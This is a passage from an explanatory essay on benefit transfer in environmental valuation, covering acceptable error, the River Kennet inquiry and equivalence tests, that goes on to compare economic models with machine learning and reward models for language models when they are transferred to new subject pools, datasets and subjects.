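where each b is the effect of one characteristic on WTP, and the x's are that characteristic's levels at the policy and study sites. A characteristic with no effect drops out, however different the sites are.

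The invented river equation from the first section shows how this differs from counting matches. It predicted 65 euros for the policy site, which has an income of 30,000 euros, a distance of 5 kilometres and one other clean river. Suppose one possible study site has the same income and distance but four other clean rivers. The equation predicts 53 euros for it. A second possible site has an income of 35,000 euros, a distance of 8 kilometres and two other clean rivers, and the equation predicts 62 euros for it. The second site differs from the policy site on all three variables, but its predicted value is much closer to the policy site's than the first site's is.

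The measure is only as reliable as the b's, and it leaves out unmeasured factors. An analyst without reliable b's can still look for a very similar site, as Exeter is to West Greenwich, but few policy sites have one. A shared label such as "upland farming region" is much weaker evidence that a transfer will be accurate. By the same reasoning, a shared subject such as medicine is also much weaker evidence when transferring between preference datasets.

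## How much error governments and courts accept

An agency can rarely prove that a study site is similar enough, so it has to decide how much error to accept, which depends on what the value is for. In a paper for the 1992 workshop on benefit transfer, Brookshire ranked the uses by the accuracy they need, and the OECD reproduces the ranking. An analyst can tolerate a large error when getting a first idea of a value or screening policy options. Policy decisions need more accuracy, and compensation claims in court need the most.

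The economist Ståle Navrud, who wrote the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on transfers, lists uses in a similar order, from cost-benefit analysis through environmental accounts and environmental charges to compensation. Transferred values affect the outcome more directly towards the end of the list. A cost-benefit analysis often has to establish only whether benefits exceed costs, and many errors are too small to change the answer. Britain, by contrast, based its landfill tax on transferred values, so an error in those values could directly change the tax bill.

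### When a 40% error changes the decision

Suppose a river clean-up costs 10 million euros and the transferred value overstates its benefits by 40%. If the estimated benefits are 30 million, the true benefits are 30/1.4, or about 21 million, and the project is still well worth doing. If the estimate is 12 million, the true benefits are about 8.6 million and the project costs more than it is worth.

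The ratio of estimated benefits to costs, r, determines how much error would reverse a decision. Approving a project is a mistake if the transferred value is too high by more than a fraction r − 1 of the true value, and rejecting one is a mistake if it is too low by more than a fraction 1 − r.

| Estimated benefits ÷ costs | Decision | Error that would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Approve | More than 200% too high |
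| 1.2 | Approve | More than 20% too high |
| 0.8 | Reject | More than 20% too low |
| 0.5 | Reject | More than 50% too low |

Navrud recommends calculating this break-even error, especially when the transfer is doubtful. Navrud thinks average errors of 25 to 40% would often be acceptable in a cost-benefit analysis. Ready and colleagues thought the same of the 38% they found in Europe, because other parts of a policy analysis are uncertain too. But the table shows why no single percentage can be acceptable for every project. Even the project with a ratio of 3 isn't completely safe, since up to one in seven of the transfers that Kaul and colleagues collected was more than 200% too high. An agency that approves whichever projects look best will also tend to pick those whose benefits it has overestimated.

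An agency can use the same reasoning to decide whether a new survey is worth its cost. Suppose the project that costs 10 million euros, with estimated benefits of 12 million, is equally likely to have true benefits of 8 or 16 million. Building it without a survey gives an average gain of 2 million. A survey that revealed the true figure would let the agency cancel the project in the bad case and gain 6 million in the good one, for an average of 3 million, so the survey is worth up to 1 million. If the estimate is 30 million and the true figure is either 20 or 40 million, the agency should build in both cases, so the survey is worth nothing. In 2007, Navrud described a Bayesian version of this calculation but considered it too complicated for routine use.

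### The River Kennet and the question of who counts

The most notorious benefit transfer in Britain went wrong in the number of people it counted, not the value per person. Thames Water, a private water company, had a temporary licence to take extra water from the Kennet, a chalk stream in the west of England, and wanted to make the licence permanent. The Environment Agency wanted to reduce the amount, and the company appealed. The OECD calls the case a judicial review, but according to Hansard (1998), the official record of debates in Parliament, it was a public inquiry, held in 1996.

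The Agency valued the benefits of protecting the river at £13.6 million, but the inquiry's inspector accepted £0.7 million. Most of the gap concerned non-use value, which is what people would pay to protect a river they never visit. The Agency followed a published manual and counted everyone in Thames Water's supply area. The inspector counted only local people, about 100,000 according to the environmental news service edie. Multiplying that by the OECD's factor of 75 would put the Agency's population at about 7.5 million.

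Thames Water said that replacing the water would cost £6.2 million. The Agency's figures put the benefits of protecting the river at more than twice that, and the inspector's put them at about a ninth. The choice of population decided whether the benefits exceeded the cost, and an error of 40% in the value per person wouldn't have changed either conclusion. The benefits would still have been £9.7 million if the Agency's value was 40% too high, and only about £1.2 million if the inspector's was 40% too low.

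The headcount can't explain the whole gap. The inspector's total consisted of £0.4 million for people who used the river and £0.3 million for people who didn't. Even if the Agency's £13.6 million had all been non-use value, it would have been only about 45 times the inspector's non-use figure. Either the inspector also changed something else, such as the value per person, or the factor of 75 is wrong.

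People elsewhere in the supply area may have valued the Kennet somewhat, so calling the larger count an error is also too simple. The inspector's figures imply a non-use value of about £3 for each local person. If the other 7.4 million people valued the river at an average of 74 pence, about a quarter as much, total benefits would have equalled the £6.2 million cost. The total therefore depended on how quickly the value falls with distance, which neither headcount measured. *The Axford Debate Revisited*, named after the village where the company took its water, used a national survey about a different natural area to test ways of accounting for this decline. It found that simple methods like the one at the inquiry could give much larger totals than methods that allowed values to fall with distance.

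Michael Ancram, the local member of Parliament, was certain the rejected valuation had been a significant factor in the government's decision. The minister, Angela Eagle, replied that the decision rested on the environmental evidence. The inspector had found that taking the water could lower the river by only about 3 centimetres. The company kept its basic allowance but could take the extra water only at higher river flows than before, and only for another ten years. Eagle also told Parliament that rivers vary so much that contested cases would almost certainly need their own detailed studies. This is a reason not to rely on transfers at all in such cases, even if the households are counted carefully.

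Navrud's guidance, written nine years later, makes identifying the affected population the second of seven steps. Navrud based the steps on an earlier American guide by Desvousges and colleagues, which put this step last. For a small river with many substitutes nearby, Navrud would count only the people of the municipality. For a site with few substitutes in the region, he would count several communities or the whole county, and for a national park the whole country. These rules are crude, but an analyst who follows them has to choose a population before knowing what total it will produce.

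### A jury values a day at the beach

On 7 February 1990 the tanker American Trader ran over its own anchor off Huntington Beach in southern California and spilled about 417,000 gallons of crude oil, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *American Trader*. Beaches along 15 miles of coast closed for five weeks. Most of the companies involved settled, but the case against the ship's owner, Attransco, went to a jury in 1997.

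Economists for the public authorities used benefit transfer to value the lost recreation. They also had to estimate how many people would have gone to the beach without the spill, so they counted visitors and repeatedly questioned lifeguards and parking attendants. The jury valued a day at the beach at $13.19, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pollution Resolution*. It awarded $12.8 million for lost recreation and $5.3 million in penalties.

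Any error in a damages estimate can change what the defendant pays, whereas a cost-benefit analysis can reach the same decision despite an error if the gap between benefits and costs is large enough. If the $13.19 value and the boating values were both 40% too high, Attransco owed about $9.1 million for lost recreation and the jury overcharged it by $3.7 million. Overestimating the number of lost visits by 40% would have had the same effect.

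The value per day is also ambiguous. It can mean what people would pay to visit this beach instead of the next one along the coast, or what they would pay to visit any beach instead of staying at home. The second amount is normally larger, and it was probably closer to what people lost in 1990, because the spill affected most beaches along a long stretch of coast. It would probably be too high for a spill that closed a single beach.

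Attransco's lawyer objected less to the number than to the method, calling it "a broad hypothetical theory" and arguing that the law prefers "specific people, specific injuries". The parties later settled for $16 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$16-million settlement reached in ’90 oil spill*, so no appeal court ruled on the objection. The case shows that a transferred value can persuade a jury, even in the use where Brookshire and Navrud thought accuracy mattered most, but it doesn't show how large an error a court would allow.

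### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A study reporting that transferred and measured values were "not significantly different" gives an agency only weak evidence that a transfer method works. Kristofersson and Navrud (2005) explain in *Validity Tests of Benefit Transfer* that a transfer can pass such a test because the data are imprecise. Suppose an original survey finds a willingness to pay (WTP) of $100 per household per year and the transferred value is $110, a transfer error of 10%. If the standard error of the difference is $4, the $10 gap is 2.5 standard errors, and an ordinary test at the 5% level rejects the transfer. If the standard error is $8, the gap is only 1.25 standard errors, and the transfer passes even though the transfer error is still 10% and the data are worse.

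In a Dutch study of meadowland, Brouwer and Spaninks concluded that a transfer was "statistically valid" even though average willingness to pay (WTP) in the two samples differed by 27% of the larger value. One sample had 455 people and an average WTP of 74.2, while the other had 56 people and an average of 54.5. The standard error of the difference was about 12.7, so any gap up to about 25, or 34%, would have passed the test.

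The ordinary test assumes that the values are equal unless the data show otherwise. Kristofersson and Navrud argue that it should assume they differ, because economic theory gives no reason to expect equal values in places with different incomes, prices and substitutes. They make an exception when the same population values the same good at two different times.

### An equivalence test with a 20% tolerance

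An equivalence test assumes that a transfer is inaccurate unless the data show otherwise. Kristofersson and Navrud borrowed it from pharmaceutical research, where companies use it to show that two drugs have the same effect.

1. Choose the tolerance before looking at the results. A tolerance of 20% of the original $100 is $20.
2. Take as the starting assumption that the true values differ by $20 or more.
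3. Calculate the difference between the estimates, D = 110 − 100 = $10, and its standard error, SE.
4. Test separately whether the true difference is above −$20 and whether it is below +$20. At the 5% level with large samples, both (D + 20)/SE and (20 − D)/SE must be at least 1.645.
5. Accept the two values as equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −$20 and +$20.

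| Standard error | Ordinary test | (D + 20)/SE | (20 − D)/SE | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Rejects the transfer | 7.5 | 2.5 | $3.4 to $16.6 | Equivalent |
| $8 | Doesn't reject it | 3.75 | 1.25 | −$3.2 to $23.2 | Equivalence not shown |

These results are the opposite of the ordinary test's. With the smaller standard error, the difference between the values is statistically significant but too small to matter.

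When Kristofersson and Navrud applied the test to the Dutch meadows, the transfer failed even with a tolerance of 50%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41, which extends past the limit of 37 (half of 74.2). They concluded that the values must be different, but that goes too far because the interval also includes zero. The samples were too small to settle the question. In their later chapter, *Can Use and Non-Use Values Be Transferred Across Countries?*, they are more careful and treat a failed equivalence test as a failure to show equivalence, not as proof of a difference.

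Passing the test takes a lot of data. If two surveys are as noisy as those in Ready and Navrud's example from the first section, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of about $28. With a tolerance of $20, they would fail even if their estimates were identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true values are equal, the surveys would each need about 17 times as many respondents. This may partly explain why so few of the Rhode Island comparisons passed, even with a tolerance of 40%.

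The 20% figure is only a convention from drug research. Kristofersson and Navrud wanted experts to agree on tolerances for different uses of environmental values. For a single project, the break-even error is a more natural tolerance, and the test only needs to rule out overestimates that large. An agency about to approve a project with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 needs evidence that the transferred value isn't more than 20% too high, but an underestimate wouldn't change its decision. Like any convergent validity test, this one requires a survey at the policy site.

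### What official guidance recommends

In guidance for Denmark, Navrud recommends simple unit values because value functions from stated preference surveys usually explain little of the variation in willingness to pay, and many meta-regressions mostly reflect differences in survey methods. Navrud would look first for Danish studies, then for studies from other Nordic countries, the rest of Europe and finally the United States. Navrud also prefers assumptions that understate values, which makes an approval safer but a rejection less safe. The Danish agency that published the guidance does not necessarily endorse its views.

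The OECD counts eight steps in British guidance from the same period. The analyst first defines the policy change and the affected population, then examines the quality of the available studies, adjusts for differences between the sites, and tests the result's sensitivity. The technical report behind the guidance (Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues, 2010, in *Valuing Environmental Impacts*) recommends unit values for similar sites and functions for dissimilar ones. One of its case studies appears to be the five-country river survey. The report also criticises analysts for giving too little attention, in past transfers, to whether the sites were similar enough.

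In their ten recommendations from 2021, Johnston and colleagues advise analysts to choose a method according to the data available, the adjustments needed, the evidence on accuracy and the intended use, rather than recommending a default. They say analysts should then test whether the result depends on the studies they selected, the method or the population they counted, and report all of these choices. Testing the effect of the population counted would have exposed the problem with the Kennet valuation before the inquiry did. But Johnston and colleagues also worry that, without agreed standards, opponents of a policy can discredit a useful estimate by demanding a level of validity that no transfer could reach.

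The US government's written guidance on benefit transfer became stricter in January 2025, when an executive order withdrew the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, and restored the 2003 edition. The 2003 edition treats benefit transfer as a last resort that agencies must explicitly justify.

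## Economic models against flexible algorithms in predicting choices by new groups

An agency that can't survey the policy site would want to know how large its error there might be. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate a range for that error from groups that researchers have already studied. The paper also compares economic models with flexible machine learning algorithms on the same data, so it is probably the closest link between research on valuation and machine learning. It provides a larger test of the idea behind theory-based value functions than the survey answers about rivers from five countries, which were weak evidence.

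### Predicting the price of a lottery

The data come from 14 papers in experimental economics. People reported the sure sum that they valued as highly as a lottery with two possible prizes. For example, someone might value $4 as highly as an even chance of $10 or nothing. The data include about 121,000 answers from 44 groups of people, or subject pools, 30 of which come from one study of 30 countries. The pools range in size from 72 to 8,906 answers.

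Each method had to predict the sure sum from the two prizes and their probabilities, without any facts about the people, such as income. A difference in caution between pools is therefore conditional shift, while a difference in the lotteries each pool faced is covariate shift.

Cumulative prospect theory calculates a lottery's worth from curved values for gains and losses and from distorted probabilities. Four parameters set the curvature and distortion. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups lotteries using yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities, then predicts the average of people's answers in each group. Andrews and colleagues also tested expected utility theory, which has one parameter and does not distort probabilities, and kernel regression, which relies on the most similar lotteries in the training data.

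### Three measures of transfer

Let e(A → B) be a method's typical error (the root mean squared error) in predicting individual answers in pool B after fitting to pool A. The three measures are

transfer error = e(A → B)

normalized transfer error = e(A → B) / (lowest e(B → B) of any method)

transfer deterioration = e(A → B) / (e(B → B) of the same method)

The first measure has the same name as the percentage that benefit transfer studies report, but it is in dollars and concerns individual answers, so "raw error" is a clearer name here.

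Suppose prospect theory's predictions for pool B are typically off by $6 when it is fitted to pool A and by $5 when it is fitted to pool B. A random forest fitted to pool B is off by $4. Prospect theory's raw error is $6, its normalized error is 6/4 = 1.5, and its deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. The deterioration measures how much someone who keeps the same model would gain from having data from pool B, here a reduction in error from $6 to $5. It slightly overstates this gain because a model fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new answers.

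Normalizing the errors matters because the stakes differed so much between pools. The largest raw errors were in the tens of thousands of dollars for every method, economic or flexible.

An agency usually needs the average value people place on a lottery, and a transferred model with a normalized error close to 1 can still get that average wrong by enough to matter. People in the same pool disagree about what a lottery is worth, so even the best method makes large errors for individuals. If their answers typically differ from each lottery's average by $5, a method that predicts the averages perfectly has an error of $5, and a transferred model with a normalized error of 1.1 has an error of $5.50. Since squared errors add up, the transferred model's predictions of the averages are off by √(5.5² − 5²), or about $2.30.

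### Within pools and across them

Andrews and colleagues first fitted each method to nine-tenths of a pool's answers and tested it on the rest. The random forest and kernel regression each had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the forest's and expected utility's averaging 1.21 times.

They then fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentiles of each measure.

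| Method | Raw error | Normalized error | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

All four methods do about equally well in their easiest transfers, but the flexible algorithms do far worse than the economic models in the hardest ones. Expected utility had the largest errors within pools but has the lowest 95th percentile for normalized error. Someone who chose a method by its accuracy in the source pool would usually have picked one of the two with the highest upper limits for error.

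The forest wasn't usually much worse, though. It beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two were close. But its error was rarely much lower than prospect theory's and at worst was almost 33 times as large. The economic models helped mainly by avoiding very large errors.

### When every pool faces the same lotteries

The advantage largely disappeared when the lotteries didn't change between pools. In the 30-country study, 29 pools valued the same 27 lotteries and the other valued 23 of them. Among these pools, all methods had indistinguishable ranges of raw error, and prospect theory and the forest were also closer on the other two measures than in the full data. These pools account for 870 of the 1,892 pairs, so most of the forest's failures must have come from the other pairs.

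When both pools face the same lotteries, a method only has to reproduce the source pool's average answer to each one, much like copying a unit value. If people in the target pool are more cautious, every method is wrong by about the same amount. New lotteries require extrapolation, and an economic model has a formula that links one lottery to another.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary pools of people. People in the first accept $3 in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing, and both expected utility and a decision tree can fit that answer exactly. People in the second accept $4 for the same lottery, so both methods' predictions are $1 too low. People in the third accept $11 for a new lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. Expected utility predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3 because it was fitted to only one lottery,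 even though the new one always pays at least $10.

The researchers also tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries alone, without any information about people's answers. The training pool's lotteries were enough to cut the mean squared error of this prediction from 2.57 to about 1. The test pool's lotteries by themselves hardly helped. (Unless each cross-validation fold kept all of a pool's pairs together, the first result may partly reflect recognizing pools that were already in the data.)

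In three pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. The forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's when trained on one of these pools, compared with 1.43 times when trained on any other. These training-test pairs are 7% of the total but account for about 43% of the forest's average excess error over prospect theory. A careful analyst wouldn't train a forest on such narrow data, so the full results somewhat overstate the danger. Training on three pools at once also narrowed the forest's range considerably, though prospect theory's limits were still lower.

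### A forecast for a pool nobody has studied

The percentiles in the table also serve as forecasts of the error in a new pool. To compute them, the analyst holds out each observed pool in turn, predicts its answers from every other pool, and collects the errors. With 44 pools, the interval between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors has at least an 81% probability of containing the error in a 45th pool.

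The probability isn't 90% because some of the relevant errors are missing. With the new pool included, there are 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, and the analyst has observed only 1,892 of them. If the new pool is a random draw like the others, the error that the analyst is about to make is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. At least 95% of the observed errors are below the upper limit, but all 88 missing ones could be above it. The chance of staying below the limit is therefore at least 0.95 × 1,892/1,980, or about 91%. Allowing for a 9% risk at each end leaves about 81%. In general, with n observed pools, r of them used for training each time, and limits at the τ and 1 − τ quantiles,

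probability that the interval contains the new error ≥ 2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

The method needs a fair number of domains. With five pools, one of them used for training, setting the upper limit at the largest observed error guarantees only a 67% chance that the error on a new pool will stay below it. A 90% guarantee requires 19 pools, and this requirement would also limit the use of these intervals for reward models.

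The calculation assumes the domains are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely and nothing known beforehand sets the new one apart. The guarantee holds on average over the pools that might come next, so it doesn't apply to a pool the analyst already knows is unusual.

Exchangeability fails if researchers choose where to run studies for reasons related to the results. Andrews and colleagues cite a set of energy conservation experiments in which this happened. The assumption would probably also fail for an agency that values an ordinary river using studies of famous ones. It is doubtful when data from before a policy change are used to make predictions for afterwards. Even in the lottery data, 30 pools share one paper's design, so the next pool may resemble them less than they resemble each other. Treating each paper as a single domain gave similar results, but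 with only 14 domains the guarantee falls from 81% to 65%.

A weaker assumption is that any kind of pool is at most Γ times more or less likely to be the target than to be among the observed pools. The guarantee for the upper limit becomes τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²), which falls from 91% to 85% if Γ is 2. The analyst also has to recalculate the limit using the least favourable weights on the observed pools. This worst-case limit was no higher for prospect theory than for the forest at any Γ, on all three measures and at every percentile from the median up. But reweighting can't protect against a target that is unlike every observed pool.

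### Later tests and pretrained models

A 2025 version by Andrews and colleagues repeats the main finding. In the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Liang, one of the paper's authors, stresses that the economic models' advantage appears precisely when the training and test lotteries differ. Liang also cites a 2019 study by Gechter and colleagues, in which structural economic models gave better recommendations about cash transfers in new settings than black-box methods. Liang calls for more evidence on how widely the result holds.

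Theory helps prediction less when people themselves behave differently. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) transferred models between laboratory and online experiments in which people chose between two gambles. A neural network trained on laboratory choices was typically off by about 7 percentage points in predicting the share of people who chose a gamble in new laboratory problems, and by 17 points online. A psychological model called BEAST was off by 16 points online, while a random forest given psychological features as inputs was off by 13.

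Online participants split more evenly between the gambles even when one was clearly better, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to guessing and noisier decisions. Adding such noise to the network trained on laboratory choices cut its online error to 12 points, close to the 11 points of a network trained on the online choices. But the amount of noise apparently had to be estimated from the online choices, so this adjustment uses data from the target group.

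Combining theory with a flexible algorithm may work better than either alone. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 competition to predict choices between gambles. The winning entry fed the predictions of BEAST, a behavioural model, into a machine learning algorithm, and the only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. The competition didn't test transfer, because the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. But in later work, Plonsky and colleagues report that the combined model also generalizes across experimental contexts.

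Two studies from 2026 examine large pretrained models, although neither moves a fitted model to a new subject pool. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used a Google model pretrained on artificial tables to predict choices by 1,000 American adults in eight areas, including risk, delayed payments and sharing money with others. Aguiar hid a person's choices in one area, and the model predicted them from the person's other choices and from 100 other people's answers to the hidden task. Its error was 17% lower than when predicting the median answer, and the gain vanished when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people.

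Aguiar then replaced the model's final prediction step with one simple utility rule for all eight areas. The rule kept 85% of the improvement, and 78% when Aguiar fitted it without any answers from the hidden area. A restrictive economic rule can therefore carry over well when it builds on a flexible model's representation of the choices. The model still received the 100 answers to the hidden task, however, so this isn't zero-shot transfer.

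Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) show in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* that a method's accuracy on one dataset reveals little about its flexibility. On one set of real lottery valuations, a two-parameter version of prospect theory predicted about as well as TabPFN, another pretrained model for tables. They then fitted both to artificial patterns of answers that obeyed only a few basic rules, such as never valuing a lottery above its highest prize. With 100 observations, prospect theory's mean squared error was 58% of the error from predicting each lottery's expected value, while TabPFN's was about 1%. Because TabPFN could fit nearly any such pattern, its success with the real answers is much weaker evidence than prospect theory's of a rule that would hold for new lotteries.

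They also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write prediction programs. In all ten runs on the real valuations, it chose a formula from the family that includes prospect theory, whether or not it could run code. A pretrained model may therefore supply the economic structure itself, though these valuations are public and may have been in its training data.

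## Reward models tested on datasets and subjects they were not trained on

Most reward models start out as language models, so they are at least as flexible as the algorithms that did badly on new lotteries. But unlike a random forest, a language model has knowledge of medicine, law and programming from its earlier training. A reward model can therefore do well or badly on new data. In one set of tests, models trained on a different dataset did between 14 percentage points worse and 7 points better than a model trained on the target dataset.

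### The same aim, a different dataset

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all three with the same aim, using no labels from the other two for training. People supplied the preferences in Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback.

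The tables show pairwise accuracy in per cent for models trained on each dataset's original labels. The first figure in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the second is for Qwen3-8B. Both are language models with about 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
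| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

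The drop from a model's own test set to a new one is a poor measure of transfer because the two test sets can differ in difficulty. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test set, while the one trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 5 points lower on HelpSteer3. Anthropic Helpful is hard for every model, including those trained on it. On either dataset, the model trained on the other one scores about 12 points lower than a model trained on that dataset. Andrews and colleagues use the same kind of comparison in their deterioration measure.

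By that standard, the average loss is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Even the 8.4-point average understates the worst losses, because guessing already gets 50%. On Anthropic Helpful, models trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing by less than half as much as a model trained on that dataset does.

The small loss for harmlessness is mostly due to PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on either of the other datasets beat those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Excluding it as a target raises the average loss to 5.9 points. RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs, yet models trained on it score highest on PKU-SafeRLHF. One possible reason is that PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than its test labels, so models could learn the same preference better from a cleaner dataset. These results show that the accuracy of a model trained on the target dataset isn't an upper limit,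 just as a survey estimate from the policy site isn't the true value.

Le and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. With the simplest version of that training, accuracy on a new dataset was 6.4 points below that of a model trained on that dataset. With the original labels the gap was still 5.2 points, so most of the loss came from changing datasets rather than the poorer labels.

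Larger models transferred better on average. Le and colleagues also trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the original labels. Models with 8 billion parameters were more accurate than these by an average of 2.2 points on the training dataset and 3.6 points on the others. But among Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the larger was a point less accurate than the smaller on Anthropic Helpful.

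A few points of pairwise accuracy can matter when a reward model is used to choose among several responses. Le and colleagues tested some of the Llama models trained on a small model's labels by having them pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best response 54% of the time, and those trained on the two other datasets did so 44 to 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

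These datasets differ simultaneously in prompts, response length and style, and the instructions given to annotators. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore can't separate covariate shift from conditional shift.

### From mathematics to law

Tests across subjects mostly use a different kind of reward model, which scores each step of a worked solution for correctness. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models that other teams had trained on mathematics, using college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the reward model's scores helped to choose among their answers.

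The method, called weighted majority voting, adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a solution's score was the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose three solutions reach answer A and score 0.2 each, while two reach answer B and score 0.9 each. B wins by 1.8 to 0.6, although A would win an ordinary vote. A scorer that gave every solution the same score would reproduce the ordinary vote, so a gain of zero means the scorer contributed nothing useful.

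| Subject | Ordinary majority vote (%) | Gain with Math-Shepherd (points) | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 1.73 | 4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 3.34 | 2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| Law | 35.93 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| History | 49.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

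Both scorers help in physics and chemistry but do almost nothing in subjects that need little calculation. The individual figures are rough because each subject had at most 150 questions. Math-Shepherd's gain in law is about two questions, and even the largest gain in mathematics is about seven.

Further training can reduce the scorers' weakness in law. Zeng and colleagues trained a mathematics scorer further on solutions from all 14 subjects, and it then beat the ordinary vote in law by 7.9 points. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM beat the vote by 1.3 points in that comparison, apparently with more solutions per question. Some of the improvement might have come from familiarity with the format of the questions. To check, they trained two more scorers on equally large sets in that format, one with only mathematics and one with a mixture of subjects. The scorer trained on the mixture did better, even in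 mathematics.

### From mathematics to code

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* seems to contradict this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one step scorer on mathematics and another on programming, both starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model. They used each to choose among four or eight candidate programs from three language models, on four programming benchmarks. The mathematics-trained scorer did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and the code-trained one in 2. On average, choosing with the mathematics-trained scorer solved 63.6% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the code-trained scorer and 60.8% for majority voting.

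The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. The mathematics-trained scorer gained 2.7 points over majority voting in programming, about the same as Zeng and colleagues' scorers gained in physics. Programming, like physics, depends on long chains of deduction in which one wrong step can make the result wrong.

Chen and colleagues' comparison also favours transfer, because the two scorers' labels differed in quality as well as subject. The mathematics data included a well-known set labelled by people, and the researchers had filtered it by keeping only steps on which several language models agreed about the error. The code labels came from a language model. On code, good mathematics labels did as well as code labels that were probably poorer. An agency faces the same choice when its only local survey is poor and a better one exists elsewhere.

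A lack of subject knowledge may limit these reward models in law and history. A reward model can't mark down a false statement about contract law unless its underlying language model has learned the relevant law. Zeng and colleagues offer this explanation for why a reward model built on a language model specialised in mathematics gained less from multi-subject training than one built on a general model.

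### A rule that holds in one subject and fails in another

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, show that the type of reward model matters too. They trained four types on the same 14 subjects. Two judged the whole solution and two judged it step by step. Within each pair, one output only a score, while the other wrote a critique before reaching a verdict.

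In mathematics, among scorers that output only a number, those that scored each step beat those that scored whole solutions. That advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects, where the scorer that wrote a critique of the whole solution did best overall. Lee and colleagues then tested the trained scorers on three other benchmarks, in graduate-level science, medicine and law. The same scorer did best in science, while in medicine and law both types that wrote critiques clearly beat the two that didn't. The scorers had already trained on law and health questions, so the medicine and law benchmarks were new datasets on familiar subjects.

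The step scorers struggled because their training assumed that every step after a wrong one is also wrong. But language models sometimes recover from a mistake. In the mathematics benchmark where people labelled every step, 15.3% of cases contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer, and the step scorers did particularly badly on these.

Longer solutions make the problem worse. In a hypothetical case where a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of good steps and the errors are independent, a sound five-step solution has a 77% chance of having every step accepted, while a sound 20-step solution has only a 36% chance. A test on short solutions in the source domain would hardly reveal the problem.

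### Code training that helped with chat

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, found apparent transfer to subjects much less similar to the training data. They trained a reward model, CodeScaler, on about 52,600 pairs of programs in which one passed every test and the other failed at least one, plus some pairs in which the worse program answered a different problem. On RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models, CodeScaler was more accurate than its predecessor by 3.3 points on code, 4.9 on mathematics and 2.4 on chat. Accuracy on safety hardly changed.

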